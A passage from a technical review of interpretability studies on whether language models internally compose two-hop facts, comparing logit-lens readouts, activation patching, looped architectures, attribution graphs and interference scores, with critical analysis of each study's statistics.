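| Practised | Full-run | 97.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Isolated | Full-run | 83.7% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

Ye and colleagues conclude that decodability does not correlate with the emergence of reasoning, and their results for practised facts support this. In phase 1, when the model could answer few new questions, they could decode the intermediate answer with the logit lens 92.1% of the time. This later rose to 98.8%, a small increase compared with the improvement in accuracy.

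For isolated facts, the evidence that the intermediate answer is detectable despite wrong final answers depends on the readout. In phase 2, the model can use practised facts as a first hop but can't yet use isolated ones. The full-run readout supports the claim, since it shows almost no difference between the two kinds of fact (99.9% against 98.6%). But the direct readout shows a gap of 17.5 points (98.8% against 81.3%), which almost disappears in phase 3, when the model learns to use isolated facts as a first hop. Ye and colleagues report no significant difference between the two kinds of fact in phase 2, which doesn't fit their direct readout.

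Decodability therefore tracks generalisation to some extent, at least with the logit lens, although three measurements are too few to say how closely. It is still a poor guide to whether the model will answer correctly. In phase 2, the intermediate answer was decodable for 81.3% of the questions that start with an isolated fact, but the model had not yet learned to answer such questions.

Wang and colleagues found something similar in their model. The intermediate answer ranked high at layer 5 throughout the long period of improvement. At the start, replacing the vector at that position had very little effect on the final answer, but the effect grew as accuracy on new questions rose. They think that before this, the model mostly linked the whole question directly to its answer.

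These transformers compute each vector only from the text up to that position, so the vector at "mother" is the same whether the question is about Ann's mother or her mother's employer. The model has learned every fact individually, so it must be able to output "Beth" from that position. This is why the intermediate answer is so easy to decode, and decoding it may only mean that the model has learned who Ann's mother is. Khandelwal and Pavlick's prompts never ask for a book's author, so decoding "John Boyne" is somewhat better evidence that the model uses the compositional route.

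Another experiment by Ye and colleagues suggests that readability depends on this training with single facts. They removed the single-fact versions of all the practised facts and kept only the two-hop questions that use them. At first, the model could still answer some of the missing single-fact questions, so it apparently represented the intermediate answers in a form it could output. It later lost this ability, while its accuracy on new two-hop questions continued to rise. When a separate experiment removed only some of the practised facts, the model kept the ability. A model can thus learn to compose and stop representing the intermediate answer in a form it can output.

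### How closely the vectors cluster

Because decoding was a poor guide, Ye and colleagues tried a measure that doesn't involve the vocabulary. If Beth is Ann's mother, David's neighbour and Emma's boss, a model that composes well should represent her similarly in all three cases, so that the same second hop works each time.

For one intermediate answer, let h₁ to hₙ be its layer-5 vectors from questions with a practised first fact, and u₁ to uₘ its vectors from questions with an isolated first fact. The two scores are:

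c = (h₁ + … + hₙ) / n

cohesion = average of cos(hᵢ, c) over all hᵢ

alignment = average of cos(uⱼ, c) over all uⱼ

Here c is the centre of the practised vectors, and cos is the cosine similarity used earlier for the translation test. Cohesion is 1 if all the practised vectors point in the same direction. It stays above 0 even when they are unrelated, because c is an average that includes each of them. Two vectors at right angles have a cohesion of 0.71, and 20 vectors all at right angles to each other have a cohesion of 0.22. The researchers average both scores over all intermediate answers.

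In their small model, cohesion rose with accuracy on new combinations of practised facts. Alignment began to rise later, along with accuracy on questions with an isolated first fact. Both scores therefore followed the phases of learning better than decodability did.

But cohesion did not track accuracy in a larger model. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on the same data, cohesion settled early while accuracy rose gradually. They conclude that clustering is necessary but not sufficient, since the model must also learn the second hop. Alignment still followed accuracy closely, even through large fluctuations. That makes sense because by then the model had already learned the second hop for practised facts and lacked only a usable first hop.

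The vector swaps described earlier are better evidence that clustering is *necessary* than the fact that clustering and accuracy rise together, which is not enough on its own. Zhang and colleagues ran the swaps separately for practised and isolated facts. Vectors from practised facts became interchangeable first, at about the time the model learned to combine such facts. Vectors from isolated facts became interchangeable later, again as accuracy rose. When the researchers replaced the vector with random noise, the model usually failed, so it did depend on the vector's contents.

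### Why isolated facts fail as a second hop

None of this helps when the second fact is isolated. Zhang and colleagues' eight-layer model represents the intermediate answer by layer 5, but even after 3.5 million training steps it almost never gives the right final answer to these questions. They attribute this to the upper layers being able to look up only facts that were used as a second hop in training. Wang and colleagues proposed a similar explanation in 2024, arguing that training does not push a model to store a second copy of a fact in the upper layers if no training question uses it as a second hop.

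To test this, Zhang and colleagues first checked how well a linear map could reproduce the effect of the layers after layer 5. For single facts, it reproduced the final vector almost perfectly, which suggests that these layers only convert a finished answer into the output format. For two-hop questions, the map did much worse at layer 5, so the upper layers must do something more complicated.

They also blocked attention between positions in layers 6–8. For a single fact, such as Beth's birthplace, blocking attention from "birthplace" to "Beth" had little effect because the lower layers had already found the answer. For a two-hop question, blocking attention from the second relation to the position where the model represents the intermediate answer reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

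In their most direct test, they took layer-5 vectors for entities and relations, as these occur inside two-hop questions, and combined them into isolated facts. They then trained only layers 6–8 to give the right answers from these vectors, alternating this with ordinary training. Accuracy on questions with an isolated second fact rose substantially, although the model had not seen any two-hop questions that used those facts. This is good evidence that the upper layers were the problem in this model.

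The explanation would also account for why Balesni and colleagues' Llama 3 8B failed to combine facts stored in the right order across its layers, a failure that counts against timing as the only cause. Storing a fact in the upper layers is not enough if those layers haven't learned to retrieve it from a vector for the intermediate answer.

### Using the same layers twice

The looped architecture, the remedy mentioned earlier, uses the same four layers twice, so the model needs no second copy of a fact. This works only if the vector for Beth at the end of the first pass resembles the vector the model gets when her name appears in a question.

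Zhang and colleagues compared the layer-5 vector for an intermediate answer with the layer-1 vector for the same entity in a single-fact question. The vectors' cosine similarity was 0.81 in the looped model but −0.003 in the ordinary model, where they were essentially unrelated.

The looped models, one based on GPT-2 and one on Llama, were trained from scratch on either invented facts or real facts from Wikidata. The table shows their accuracy on new two-hop questions.

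| Design and data | Both facts practised | Only the first isolated | Only the second isolated | Both isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, invented | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama, invented | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-2, Wikidata | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama, Wikidata | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

Ordinary models scored close to zero when the second fact was isolated, so the improvement is large, but its exact size is less certain. The first row of the table shows the looped model at 97% when only the first fact is isolated and 84% when both are. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and colleagues give 80% and 60%. They don't explain the difference, though they do report that looped models with more layers did better.

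Even models that reuse their layers can represent the intermediate answer long before they give the right final answer. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, tracked such a model on questions with isolated facts. By about 300,000 training steps, it consistently represented the correct intermediate answer in its middle layers, but its accuracy stabilised only after a million steps.

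They also taught 2,000 new facts to models that had already been trained. The models could often use a new fact for the first hop immediately, but they failed when they needed one for the second hop, even though they had found the right intermediate answer. Sharing layers therefore didn't give the models a general ability to combine any facts they learn. They still needed further training on the new facts and their combinations.

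He and colleagues also found the opposite case. They trained a model with additional questions that used each isolated fact as a second hop but not as a first hop. The model learned to answer new questions about the isolated facts correctly, yet the correct intermediate answer didn't appear in its middle layers. Afterwards, it couldn't combine new facts with old ones. Two models with similar accuracy on the original questions thus differed in whether the intermediate answer was detectable and in what they could learn next.

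### From small models to large ones

With a small model, researchers can remove a fact from one position in the training questions and see exactly what the model can no longer do. These experiments show that a transformer can represent the right intermediate answer and have learned the second fact, yet still answer incorrectly. Too little training on using that fact in the second step can cause this.

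These studies don't show how often this happens in large pretrained models, whose training differs in ways that could matter. The small models learned from meaningless symbols, each a single token, in questions that always named both relations. Their training data also contained far more combinations than most real text probably does. Zhang and colleagues used 7.2 two-hop questions for every practised fact. They cite a ratio of about 0.5 for the facts in 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of multi-hop questions, and note that models trained at such a low ratio don't learn to compose. But a well-known fact may appear in thousands of different contexts in a large model's training data. It isn't clear which of the three phases, if any, describes such a model. Ye and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary guidance for large models.

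Pretrained models provide weaker evidence for a similar conclusion. Back-patching and back attention both help by returning information from upper layers to lower ones, as expected if lower layers are better at looking up facts. However, neuron measurements in Llama 2 7B suggest that its upper layers hold some second-hop facts, whereas the small models' upper layers lacked isolated facts, so in a large model the second hop may be too weak more often than it is absent.

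Combining the two approaches could test whether large models fail for the same reason as small ones. If they do, back-patching should help most when the second fact rarely serves as a second step in the training text. OLMo 7B would suit this test because its training text is public, so researchers could count how often each fact occurs in that role.

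## Testing whether the model uses the intermediate answer

A readable intermediate answer may be only a by-product of finding the final one, and a readout can't rule this out. To test whether a model uses John Boyne to get from *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* to 1971, researchers have to replace its internal representation of him and check what year the model then gives.

The replacement should produce a particular new answer, as in Ye and colleagues' tests of small trained models, because random damage could also stop the model from giving the old one. If researchers replace Boyne with John Grisham, who was born in 1955, a model that uses the author should answer 1955. In symbols, replacing f(x) with f(x′) should turn g(f(x)) into g(f(x′)). In a pretrained model, a vector from a question about Grisham's birth year may already contain 1955, so even a model that ignores authors might output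 it. Taking the vector from a different question about Grisham, such as which university he attended, is safer.

### Patching between tasks with the same first step

Khandelwal and Pavlick took this precaution with Llama 3 3B by using pairs of tasks that share f but differ in g. Suppose the model has to give the Spanish antonym of "bogus" in one run, going from "authentic" to "auténtico", and the German antonym of "philosophical" in another, going from "practical" to "praktisch". They copy one vector from the German run into the Spanish run. If the vector represents "practical" and the Spanish run uses it, the model should favour "práctico", which is the answer to neither question.

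They chose the vectors and questions as follows:

1. In the German run, they take the vector from the layer and position where the intermediate answer ranks highest. They use it only if the reciprocal rank there is at least 0.5, meaning first or second place.
2. They put this vector into the Spanish run at a fixed place, layer 18 of 28 and about 71% of the way through the query's tokens. This is the median location of the peak among intermediate answers that reach 0.5.
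3. They do this separately for two groups of Spanish questions. In the compositional group, the intermediate answer originally reached at least 0.5. In the direct group, it never got above 0.2, or fifth place.

For the antonym tasks, the average changes were:

| Answer | Example | Change after patching |
|---|---|---|
| Original antonym in Spanish, g(f(x)) | auténtico | −0.95 |
| Original antonym in German, g′(f(x)) | authentisch | −0.40 |
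| New antonym in Spanish, g(f(x′)) | práctico | +0.20 |
| New antonym in German, g′(f(x′)) | praktisch | +0.24 |

Khandelwal and Pavlick don't give a unit for these changes, and their size is hard to interpret without one. They are very unlikely to be probabilities, because the first two answers lose 1.35 between them, and the probabilities of two different words can't add up to more than 1 (unless the Spanish and German words often start with the same token). Reciprocal ranks, which the study uses elsewhere, fit better. If the changes are in reciprocal rank, the original answer falls from first place to around twentieth, while "práctico" rises from far down the list to about fifth, or to first place in one case out of five. If they are in log probability, "práctico" becomes only 22% more likely.

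The patch probably removes the original answer almost every time, but produces the answer implied by the new intermediate only some of the time. The large drop in the original answer is weak evidence by itself that the model uses the intermediate answer, because a vector from another run, and often from another layer and position, could easily disrupt the output. The evidence for this is the 0.20 increase in the answer implied by the new intermediate.

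The German answer rises slightly more than the Spanish one, although the model is doing the Spanish task. Khandelwal and Pavlick infer that, besides the English antonym, the vector contains either the German answer itself or a representation of the task of translating into German.

Translation is also an awkward choice for this test, because "practical", "práctico" and "praktisch" mean the same thing. A model could represent the meaning in a form common to all languages and choose the language only at the end. The vector might then contain the German run's finished answer, and the Spanish run would only express it in Spanish. This is a realistic possibility, because *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports both language-specific mechanisms and mechanisms that work across languages in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024.

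The product tasks avoid this problem, since a company's chief executive and its headquarters have little in common. If a vector from a question about where the PlayStation's maker is headquartered makes the model name Sony's chief executive instead of Nintendo's, the vector must have represented Sony. This would be the most convincing evidence, but the effects Khandelwal and Pavlick found on these tasks were smaller than those for the antonyms.

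In arithmetic, they patched vectors from the task of adding 10 and doubling into the task of adding 100 and doubling. This mainly made the original answer less likely and the answer from the other run more likely. They suggest that the vector may simply have contained that answer. The test can't show whether the vector contained the intermediate result or the final answer, because the two tasks share the second step and differ only in the first. Suppose the vector comes from the run that turns 699 into 709 and then 1,418. The answer is 1,418 whether the vector carries 709 and the model doubles it, or the vector already carries 1,418.

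The best evidence for two distinct routes is that patching had clearly larger effects on compositional questions than on direct ones, both overall and within the product tasks. The trace therefore seems to mark a real difference in how the model processes the two groups, which a readout alone could not establish.

The patching experiment is weaker evidence that the direct questions skip the intermediate answer. The researchers patched these questions at the place where *other* questions had the clearest trace of the intermediate answer, so they could have missed one that the model represents elsewhere or in another form. They also left out questions with scores between 0.2 and 0.5, so the experiment can't show whether there are two separate routes or a gradual change from one to the other. The clearest example of the direct route, the birth years of film directors, doesn't suit this design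 because none of the other 17 tasks starts by finding a film's director.

### Strengthening the intermediate answer

Instead of replacing the intermediate answer, Yang and colleagues made it slightly stronger. In the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", they took the vector h at the end of the singer's description and moved it in the direction that most increases the recall score R for Stevie Wonder:

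h(α) = h + α · ∇R(h)

Here α is the size of the change and ∇R is the gradient, the direction of steepest increase. If the model uses Wonder to find the mother, its output should become more like its output for the one-hop prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They measured the similarity with a consistency score:

consistency = −½ [H(p₂, p₁) + H(p₁, p₂)], where H(q, p) = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

In this formula, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the model gives to each possible next token after the one-hop and two-hop prompts. The cross-entropy H(p, q) is large when q gives little probability to tokens that are likely under p. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and after the one-hop prompt the model gives 80% to "Lula", the right answer, and 20% to another name. If it gives them 50% each after the two-hop prompt, the consistency is −0.80, and if it gives them 70% and 30%, the consistency rises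 to −0.58.

For each prompt and layer, the researchers calculated whether consistency starts to rise or fall as α increases from zero. By chance it would rise half the time, which they confirmed on a model with random weights. At the best layer, it rose for 64% of prompts in Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, 65% with 13 billion and 61% with 70 billion. Larger models were better at the first hop but not at the second.

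A model can use the intermediate answer and still get the final answer wrong. Suppose it has wrongly learned that Stevie Wonder's mother is called Rita. If strengthening its internal representation of Wonder makes it more likely to answer "Rita" to the two-hop prompt, it is using the intermediate answer, even though its accuracy wouldn't improve. The consistency score counts such cases. A rise in consistency doesn't mean that the model gives more correct answers, or that any answer changes, because the calculation gives only the direction of a very small change.

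Some of the strongest evidence that models use the intermediate answer comes from questions about who founded a person's undergraduate university. Strengthening the model's representation of the university increased consistency for 81–86% of prompts in all three models. Yet on much the same chain, Khandelwal and Pavlick's Llama 3 3B gave fewer than ten usable right answers to almost 5,000 questions. The models and prompts differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a model may well use the university and still fail to name its founder.

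The overall figures have two weaknesses. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the best layer was the second to last, which leaves only one layer to pass on the information and look up the mother, so some of the effect there may have a simpler cause. For example, pushing a vector towards a person's name could make names in general more likely, and both prompts call for a name. Pushing the vector towards a different singer's name as a control would show how much of the effect is specific to Wonder.

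The other weakness is the baseline for how often both hops succeed together. Yang and colleagues report 46% for the same model when they replaced the song to test the first hop, and compare this with 25% for chance. But the first hop succeeded 71% of the time and the second 64%, so if the two were independent, both would succeed about 45% of the time. This estimate is approximate because the best layers differ. The 46% is therefore no evidence that the second hop works better when the first succeeds.

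### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues tried to trace the whole path from question to answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" at 98% probability. They built a replacement model that uses 30 million "features" in place of the original's feed-forward blocks. Each feature is usually inactive, and many respond to a recognisable concept such as Texas. The researchers then worked out which features activate which others for this prompt, and grouped those with related meanings.

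The resulting graph contains a two-step path. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while the word "capital" activates features that push the model to name a capital. Together, the Texas and capital features lead to "Austin". The graph also contains a direct connection from Dallas to the features for saying "Austin", which bypasses Texas. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model combines genuine two-step reasoning with shortcut reasoning in the same answer.

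The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested its predictions on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active and the model named other state capitals, mostly Albany and Sacramento. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model answered with words that aren't capitals. Suppressing features can thus remove either the place or the relation while leaving the other, as one would expect if the model combines two separate parts.

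They also replaced Texas. They found the features for California with a matching prompt about Oakland, then activated them in the Dallas prompt while suppressing those for Texas. They did the same with four other places. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives these results:

| Replacement for Texas | Strength of the new features | Top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
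| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

All five results meet the standard of a specific new answer. The Byzantine case is especially convincing because few texts can link Dallas with Constantinople. The direct path from "Dallas" was too weak to keep "Austin" in first place, even though that word stayed in the prompt throughout.

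However, the interventions pushed activations outside the model's normal range. The researchers set the Texas features to −2 times their usual activation, which goes well beyond switching them off, and places other than US states needed eight times the usual activation. The swaps therefore show that the Texas step can determine the answer, but not how much of the 98% for "Austin" normally comes through Texas rather than directly from Dallas.

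Dallas is also a hand-picked example. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they present are successes and a biased sample. They offer these cases as proof that such mechanisms exist. One example can show that a model sometimes composes, but not how often. The Dallas example does show that the two routes can operate at the same time, so labelling each question either compositional or direct may be too simple. Even when a question has a strong trace, a shortcut could still contribute to the answer.

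### Swapping a single concept

Copying a whole vector moves everything in it, including any final answer. A newer method from Anthropic changes only the part that represents a particular word. It is based on a readout that Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call the Jacobian lens:

scores = W · norm(J h)

The matrix J describes how a small change to a vector at a given layer affects the last layer's vectors at the same and later positions, averaged over 1,000 prompts. Without J, this method is the logit lens. A word ranks high if a vector like h generally makes the model more likely to output that word, either immediately or later. Because it uses J, the lens reflects cause and effect on average, but it doesn't show that the model uses the word in a particular prompt.

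The researchers confirm that when a prompt involves unwritten intermediate steps, the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the final output, whereas the Jacobian lens can find those steps. For example, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the Jacobian lens showed the intermediate answer, "nine", in the middle layers and the final answer, "seven", in later ones.

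To change a concept, researchers swap how strongly a vector points in the directions of two words. As a simplified example, take the vector (5, 1, 3), where the first number represents "soccer", the second "rugby", and the third everything else. The swap changes it to (1, 5, 3), leaving the third number the same.

Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping two items' directions brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 88% of trials. They then split each concept's vector into a part that the lens can read and a remainder. The readable part made up only 6–7% of the vector's variance, but swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

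This matters for two-hop questions because a probe could find the intermediate answer in a part of the vector that has little effect on the model's output. But naming a sport involves no second hop. In a more relevant experiment, they suppressed what the lens reads, and the model remained fluent but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. That supports the idea that readable concepts contribute to reasoning, although suppressing so much at once is a less specific test than replacing one intermediate answer.

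*Small models have a global workspace*, an informal follow-up on the forum LessWrong, replaced the intermediate answer in two-hop questions. It tested five small open models on 90 questions. The table covers only the questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | Right answers | Intermediate answer readable | Swap gives the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 7 | 5 (71%) | 0 |
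| GPT-2, 355 million | 15 | 8 (53%) | 0 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 8 | 7 (88%) | 3 (38%) |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 28 | 14 (50%) | 11 (39%) |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion, base version | 37 | 26 (70%) | 18 (49%) |

In these results, how often the intermediate answer is readable is a poor guide to how often the swap works. The intermediate answer was readable for similar shares of the models' right answers, 59% for the two GPT-2 models and 64% for the three Qwen models. Yet the swap never worked in GPT-2 (0 of 22) and worked 44% of the time in Qwen (32 of 73). The numbers are small and the post is not a formal study, but this difference is unlikely to be chance. GPT-2 may represent the intermediate answer without using it, or the swap itself may not work well in GPT-2.

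### Effects that remain hidden

A failed swap can also mean that the model has a second path to the answer. Here is an invented example for the Dallas question, in which the two-step path adds 3 points to the score for "Austin" and the direct path adds 4:

| Intervention | Score for Austin | Score for Sacramento | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 0 | Austin |
| Remove Texas | 4 | 0 | Austin |
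| Replace Texas with California | 4 | 3 | Austin |

The top answer is always "Austin", although the two-step path supplies three-sevenths of its score. A researcher who counts only changed answers would conclude that the model does not use Texas. GPT-2 could also have partial effects despite its zeros, because a swap in the post counts as successful only if the new answer ranks first. Measuring the change in score avoids this problem, as long as the paths' contributions simply add up.

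If researchers disrupt one path, later layers may rely more on another, and the scores would then understate how much the model normally uses the disrupted path. Yang and colleagues mention redundant paths as one reason their figures may be a lower bound. They also changed one layer at a time, so they could have missed a second hop that draws on several layers.

Selecting cases can make an effect look more general than it is. Khandelwal and Pavlick copied only vectors in which the intermediate answer ranked first or second, so their result describes what happens when the model receives a very clear intermediate answer. In their antonym test, the original answer lost 0.95 on average. If that is a change in reciprocal rank, the original answer nearly always ranked first beforehand, so the result applies to questions the model was already getting right. The LessWrong post also counts only such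 questions.

Neither test can therefore show whether models use the intermediate answer more often when they succeed than when they fail. To find out, researchers would have to make the same swaps in questions the model gets wrong. If the model answers 1968 for Boyne, and replacing Boyne with Grisham changes the answer to the year the model gives when asked directly about Grisham, then it was using the author but had the wrong year for Boyne.

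## Studies that find a closer link with accuracy or errors

Two other studies report a closer link between internal measures and accuracy than the weak correlation across Khandelwal and Pavlick's tasks. One compared how often the intermediate answer is decodable for two types of question, and the other predicted errors from how much the model's vectors for the two hops overlap.

### Countries and years

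*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, which introduced the SOCRATES questions, includes an analysis of the open model Mistral 7B. The researchers used the entity-description Patchscope at the end of the phrase that stands for the intermediate answer, such as "the year Scarlett Johansson was born". They included only questions for which Mistral 7B could give both facts correctly, and tried every combination of a layer to take the vector from and a layer to put it into. The model wrote three descriptions each time, and one mention of the intermediate answer in any of them counted as a success.

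The researchers could decode the intermediate answer more often when it was a country than when it was a year. The best models of 2024 were also far better at combining facts when the intermediate answer was a country, with success rates of over 80%, compared with about 6% for years. Shortcuts probably don't explain the high figures for countries. When the researchers also dropped questions whose starting entity and answer appeared together anywhere in Google's search results, success rates fell by an average of only 3% of their original value.

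So models are more accurate on the type of question whose intermediate answer is more visible. But this compares only two types, because there were too few questions about cities and universities. Even if visibility and accuracy were unrelated, the same type would rank higher on both half the time. The accuracy figures above also come from much larger models than Mistral 7B.

The two types differ in other ways. In the full dataset, 138 of the 166 country questions start from a university, and most ask for a national anthem. About 90% of the 6,975 year questions start from a person, and most ask who won a prize. Any of these differences could affect accuracy.

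The readout may also be biased towards countries, which Patchscope descriptions often mention by chance. To guard against this, the researchers replaced the usual example about Syria in the Patchscope prompt with one about the video game StarCraft. But the prompt still describes Leonardo DiCaprio as American and Samsung as South Korean, which may make the model more likely to mention a country. A description is less likely to include the right year by chance. Researchers could check for this bias by taking vectors from sentences that mention the same universities and people for unrelated reasons, and counting how often the countries and years still appear.

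As with correlations across tasks, even a real difference between the types wouldn't show that the trace differs between right and wrong answers within a type. Biran and colleagues, who used nearly the same Patchscope, did compare right and wrong answers, and found the intermediate answer almost as often in the wrong ones as in the right ones.

Written intermediate answers seem to be a much better guide to errors than internal representations. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote out its steps on SOCRATES and failed, it had written the wrong intermediate answer in 96% of cases.

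### Predicting errors from the single hops

*Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict which two-hop questions a model will get wrong without running the model on them. For example, the method uses only the model's vectors for two single-hop questions, who wrote *1984* and when George Orwell was born, to predict whether the model will get the birth year of the author of *1984* wrong.

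The method, published in June 2026, is based on superposition, the idea that a model represents far more features than its vectors have numbers, so many features have to share directions. In theory, a model can still tell the features apart as long as only a few are active at once. Lu and colleagues argue that real models do this imperfectly, and that when a question needs two features that point in similar directions, the features interfere and the model is more likely to make a mistake.

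They compute an interference score in three steps:

1. They run the model on each single-hop question and save the vector at the last token from a middle layer (layer 13 for Llama 3 3B).
2. From each vector, they subtract the average vector of its group, such as questions from related tasks or with a similar prompt format.
3. They measure how similar the directions of the two resulting vectors are.

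For n features with vectors a₁ to aₙ, the score is:

interference = the largest value, over all i, of (1/n) · Σ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|, summed over all j ≠ i

A two-hop question has only two vectors, so the score is half the absolute cosine similarity between them. It is 0 if the vectors are at right angles and 0.5 if they point in the same or opposite directions.

Subtracting the group average matters because vectors from the same group share much that is unrelated to the particular question. Suppose the first hop has the vector (10, 1), and two possible second hops have the vectors (11, 0) and (10, 2). The first hop's cosine similarity with each is 0.995, so both seem to overlap with it equally. If the group average is (10, 0) in every case, subtracting it leaves (0, 1) for the first hop and (1, 0) and (0, 2) for the second hops. The first hop's cosine similarity is then 0 with (1, 0) and 1 with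 (0, 2).

Lu and colleagues tested the score on Khandelwal and Pavlick's questions, using the same prompts of ten solved examples (Pavlick co-wrote both studies). They added new tasks, such as doubling an artist's birth year, for a total of 26. They kept only questions for which the model got both hops right, then ranked them from most to least interference.

The area under the precision-recall curve measures how well this ranking picks out errors. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of questions from the top down to that point that the model gets wrong, and recall is the share of all its errors that fall within those questions. The area is roughly the average precision as recall rises from 0 to 1. A perfect ranking has an area of 1, and a random ranking has an area equal to the model's error rate.

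| Model | Area, random ranking | Area, ranking by interference | Share of possible improvement | Correlation r with being right, per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 0.784 | 0.873 | 41% | −0.21 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.786 | 0.836 | 23% | −0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.603 | 0.699 | 24% | −0.21 |

The fourth column is calculated from the two before it. The ranking is clearly better than chance in all three models, but far from perfect. For Llama 3 3B, an r of −0.21 means that if half the questions had high interference and half had low, the model would get about 87% of the high-interference questions wrong and 70% of the low-interference ones. That difference would help a developer find difficult test questions, but it wouldn't be enough to predict whether the model will get a particular question wrong. In the other two models, the questions with the highest interference weren't quite the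 hardest, which doesn't fit the theory in its simple form.

The result depends heavily on subtracting the group averages. Without this step, the area for Llama 3 3B is 0.778, slightly worse than a random ranking, and the correlation per question becomes positive (0.18). Lu and colleagues attribute this to Simpson's paradox, because groups with different levels of interference also differ in accuracy, which hides the pattern within each group. They identified the groups in Llama 3 3B by looking at plots of its vectors, so the grouping depended partly on their judgment. For the other two models they used an automatic clustering method, and the ranking still beat chance, so choosing groups by hand probably doesn't fully explain the result.

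A more basic concern is that the score may partly measure how difficult or unfamiliar a question is. Lu and colleagues could examine this in small transformers that they trained on SCAN, a benchmark of simple commands such as "jump twice", because they knew everything in the training data. In 11 of 13 settings, interference was more closely correlated with errors than either how often the words appeared in the training data or how often they appeared together.

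They also trained models on identical SCAN data with different random starting values, kept 75 of them, and predicted each model's errors with its own interference scores and with those of the other 74. Counting from the worst predictor, a model's own scores ranked 42nd on average, compared with the 38th expected if its own vectors held no extra information. The difference is probably real (p = 0.008), but it is small, and another model's scores often predicted the errors about as well. Most of what the score measures in this experiment therefore seems to be common to all the models, such as which commands are hard to learn from that data.

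The score also worked for facts in other languages. Here, the two parts are a fact the model can recall in English and the language of the answer. For Llama 3 3B, the ranking beat chance in all ten languages tested, with areas ranging from 0.42 for Dutch, where chance was 0.22, to 0.77 for Korean, where chance was 0.71. It also beat chance in 19 of 20 tests on two other models. The exception was Chinese in Qwen2.5 14B, which was trained on a lot of Chinese text. Lu and colleagues suggest that this model may recall some facts directly in Chinese, without combining an English fact with another language.

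If that is right, interference should matter less for two-hop questions that a model answers by the direct route. Researchers could test this with Llama 3 3B, since the interference scores and the trace measurements use many of the same questions. The interference score should predict errors better on questions about antonyms in Spanish, where the intermediate answer is usually visible, than on questions about the birth years of film directors, where it almost never is.

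### A forecast is not a trace

Predicting errors from the single hops is different from detecting f(x) while the model answers. Decoding "John Boyne" during the question about *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* is evidence about what the model did in that run. The interference score comes from other runs, in which the model was about to name Boyne or had just read his name, so it is the same whether the model works out who wrote the book, goes directly from the title to the year, or fails to find either.

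The score could therefore predict errors well whichever route the model uses. Interference could disrupt the model's representation of the author before it retrieves the year. The score could also be high for pairs of facts that rarely occur together in the training text, and that rarity would make the direct route harder. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to look inside the model while it answers the two-hop question, or change its vectors and observe the effect.

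### A claimed paradox of depth

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim in *When Shallow Wins* that accuracy hides unreliable internal reasoning, but their measures are too flawed to support this. They tested Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on 500 grade-school maths problems. They counted "reasoning hops" as the layers where the average size of the vectors changes most, without decoding any intermediate answers. Their cut-off always selects the top quarter of layers, so they get seven hops in every condition, however many steps the problems need.

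Sahoo and colleagues also report inconsistent results for their main score for the quality of reasoning. The score averages 0.79 for right answers and 0.56 for wrong ones, yet they report a *negative* correlation between the score and being right. Both results can't come from the same data, because a higher average for right answers always gives a positive correlation. They attribute the negative correlation to the threshold they use to classify answers, but a threshold on the score can't change the sign of a correlation calculated from the score itself. The paper is therefore not useful evidence on either side.

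### Where the designs differ

The table compares the remaining studies, along with two from earlier sections.

| Study | Prompt names the relations | Questions | Unit of comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khandelwal and Pavlick | No | 12 tasks for Llama 3 3B | Task | Presence of f(x) |
| SOCRATES | Yes | Two types, with most shortcuts removed | Question type | Presence of f(x) |
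| Biran and colleagues | Yes | Chains of Wikidata facts | Question | Presence of f(x) |
| Lu and colleagues | No | 26 tasks | Question and task | Geometry of the two hops |
| Ye and colleagues | Yes | Invented facts | Training step | Presence, geometry and use of f(x) |

Khandelwal and Pavlick avoided naming the relations in their prompts because doing so might push a model to compose. Lu and colleagues used the same prompts, so naming the relations can't explain why they could predict errors. Naming them doesn't guarantee a close link with accuracy either, since Biran and colleagues named both relations and found little difference between right and wrong answers.

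Khandelwal and Pavlick also tested prompts that begin with an instruction, such as "Add 100, multiply by 2." The compositionality gap shrank faster with model size on these prompts, but they didn't test whether instructions change the correlation between trace and accuracy. Pointing a model to the intermediate answer may not help it much. When the SOCRATES researchers told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to think step by step internally and to use the person's birth year, it still succeeded only 6.1% of the time.

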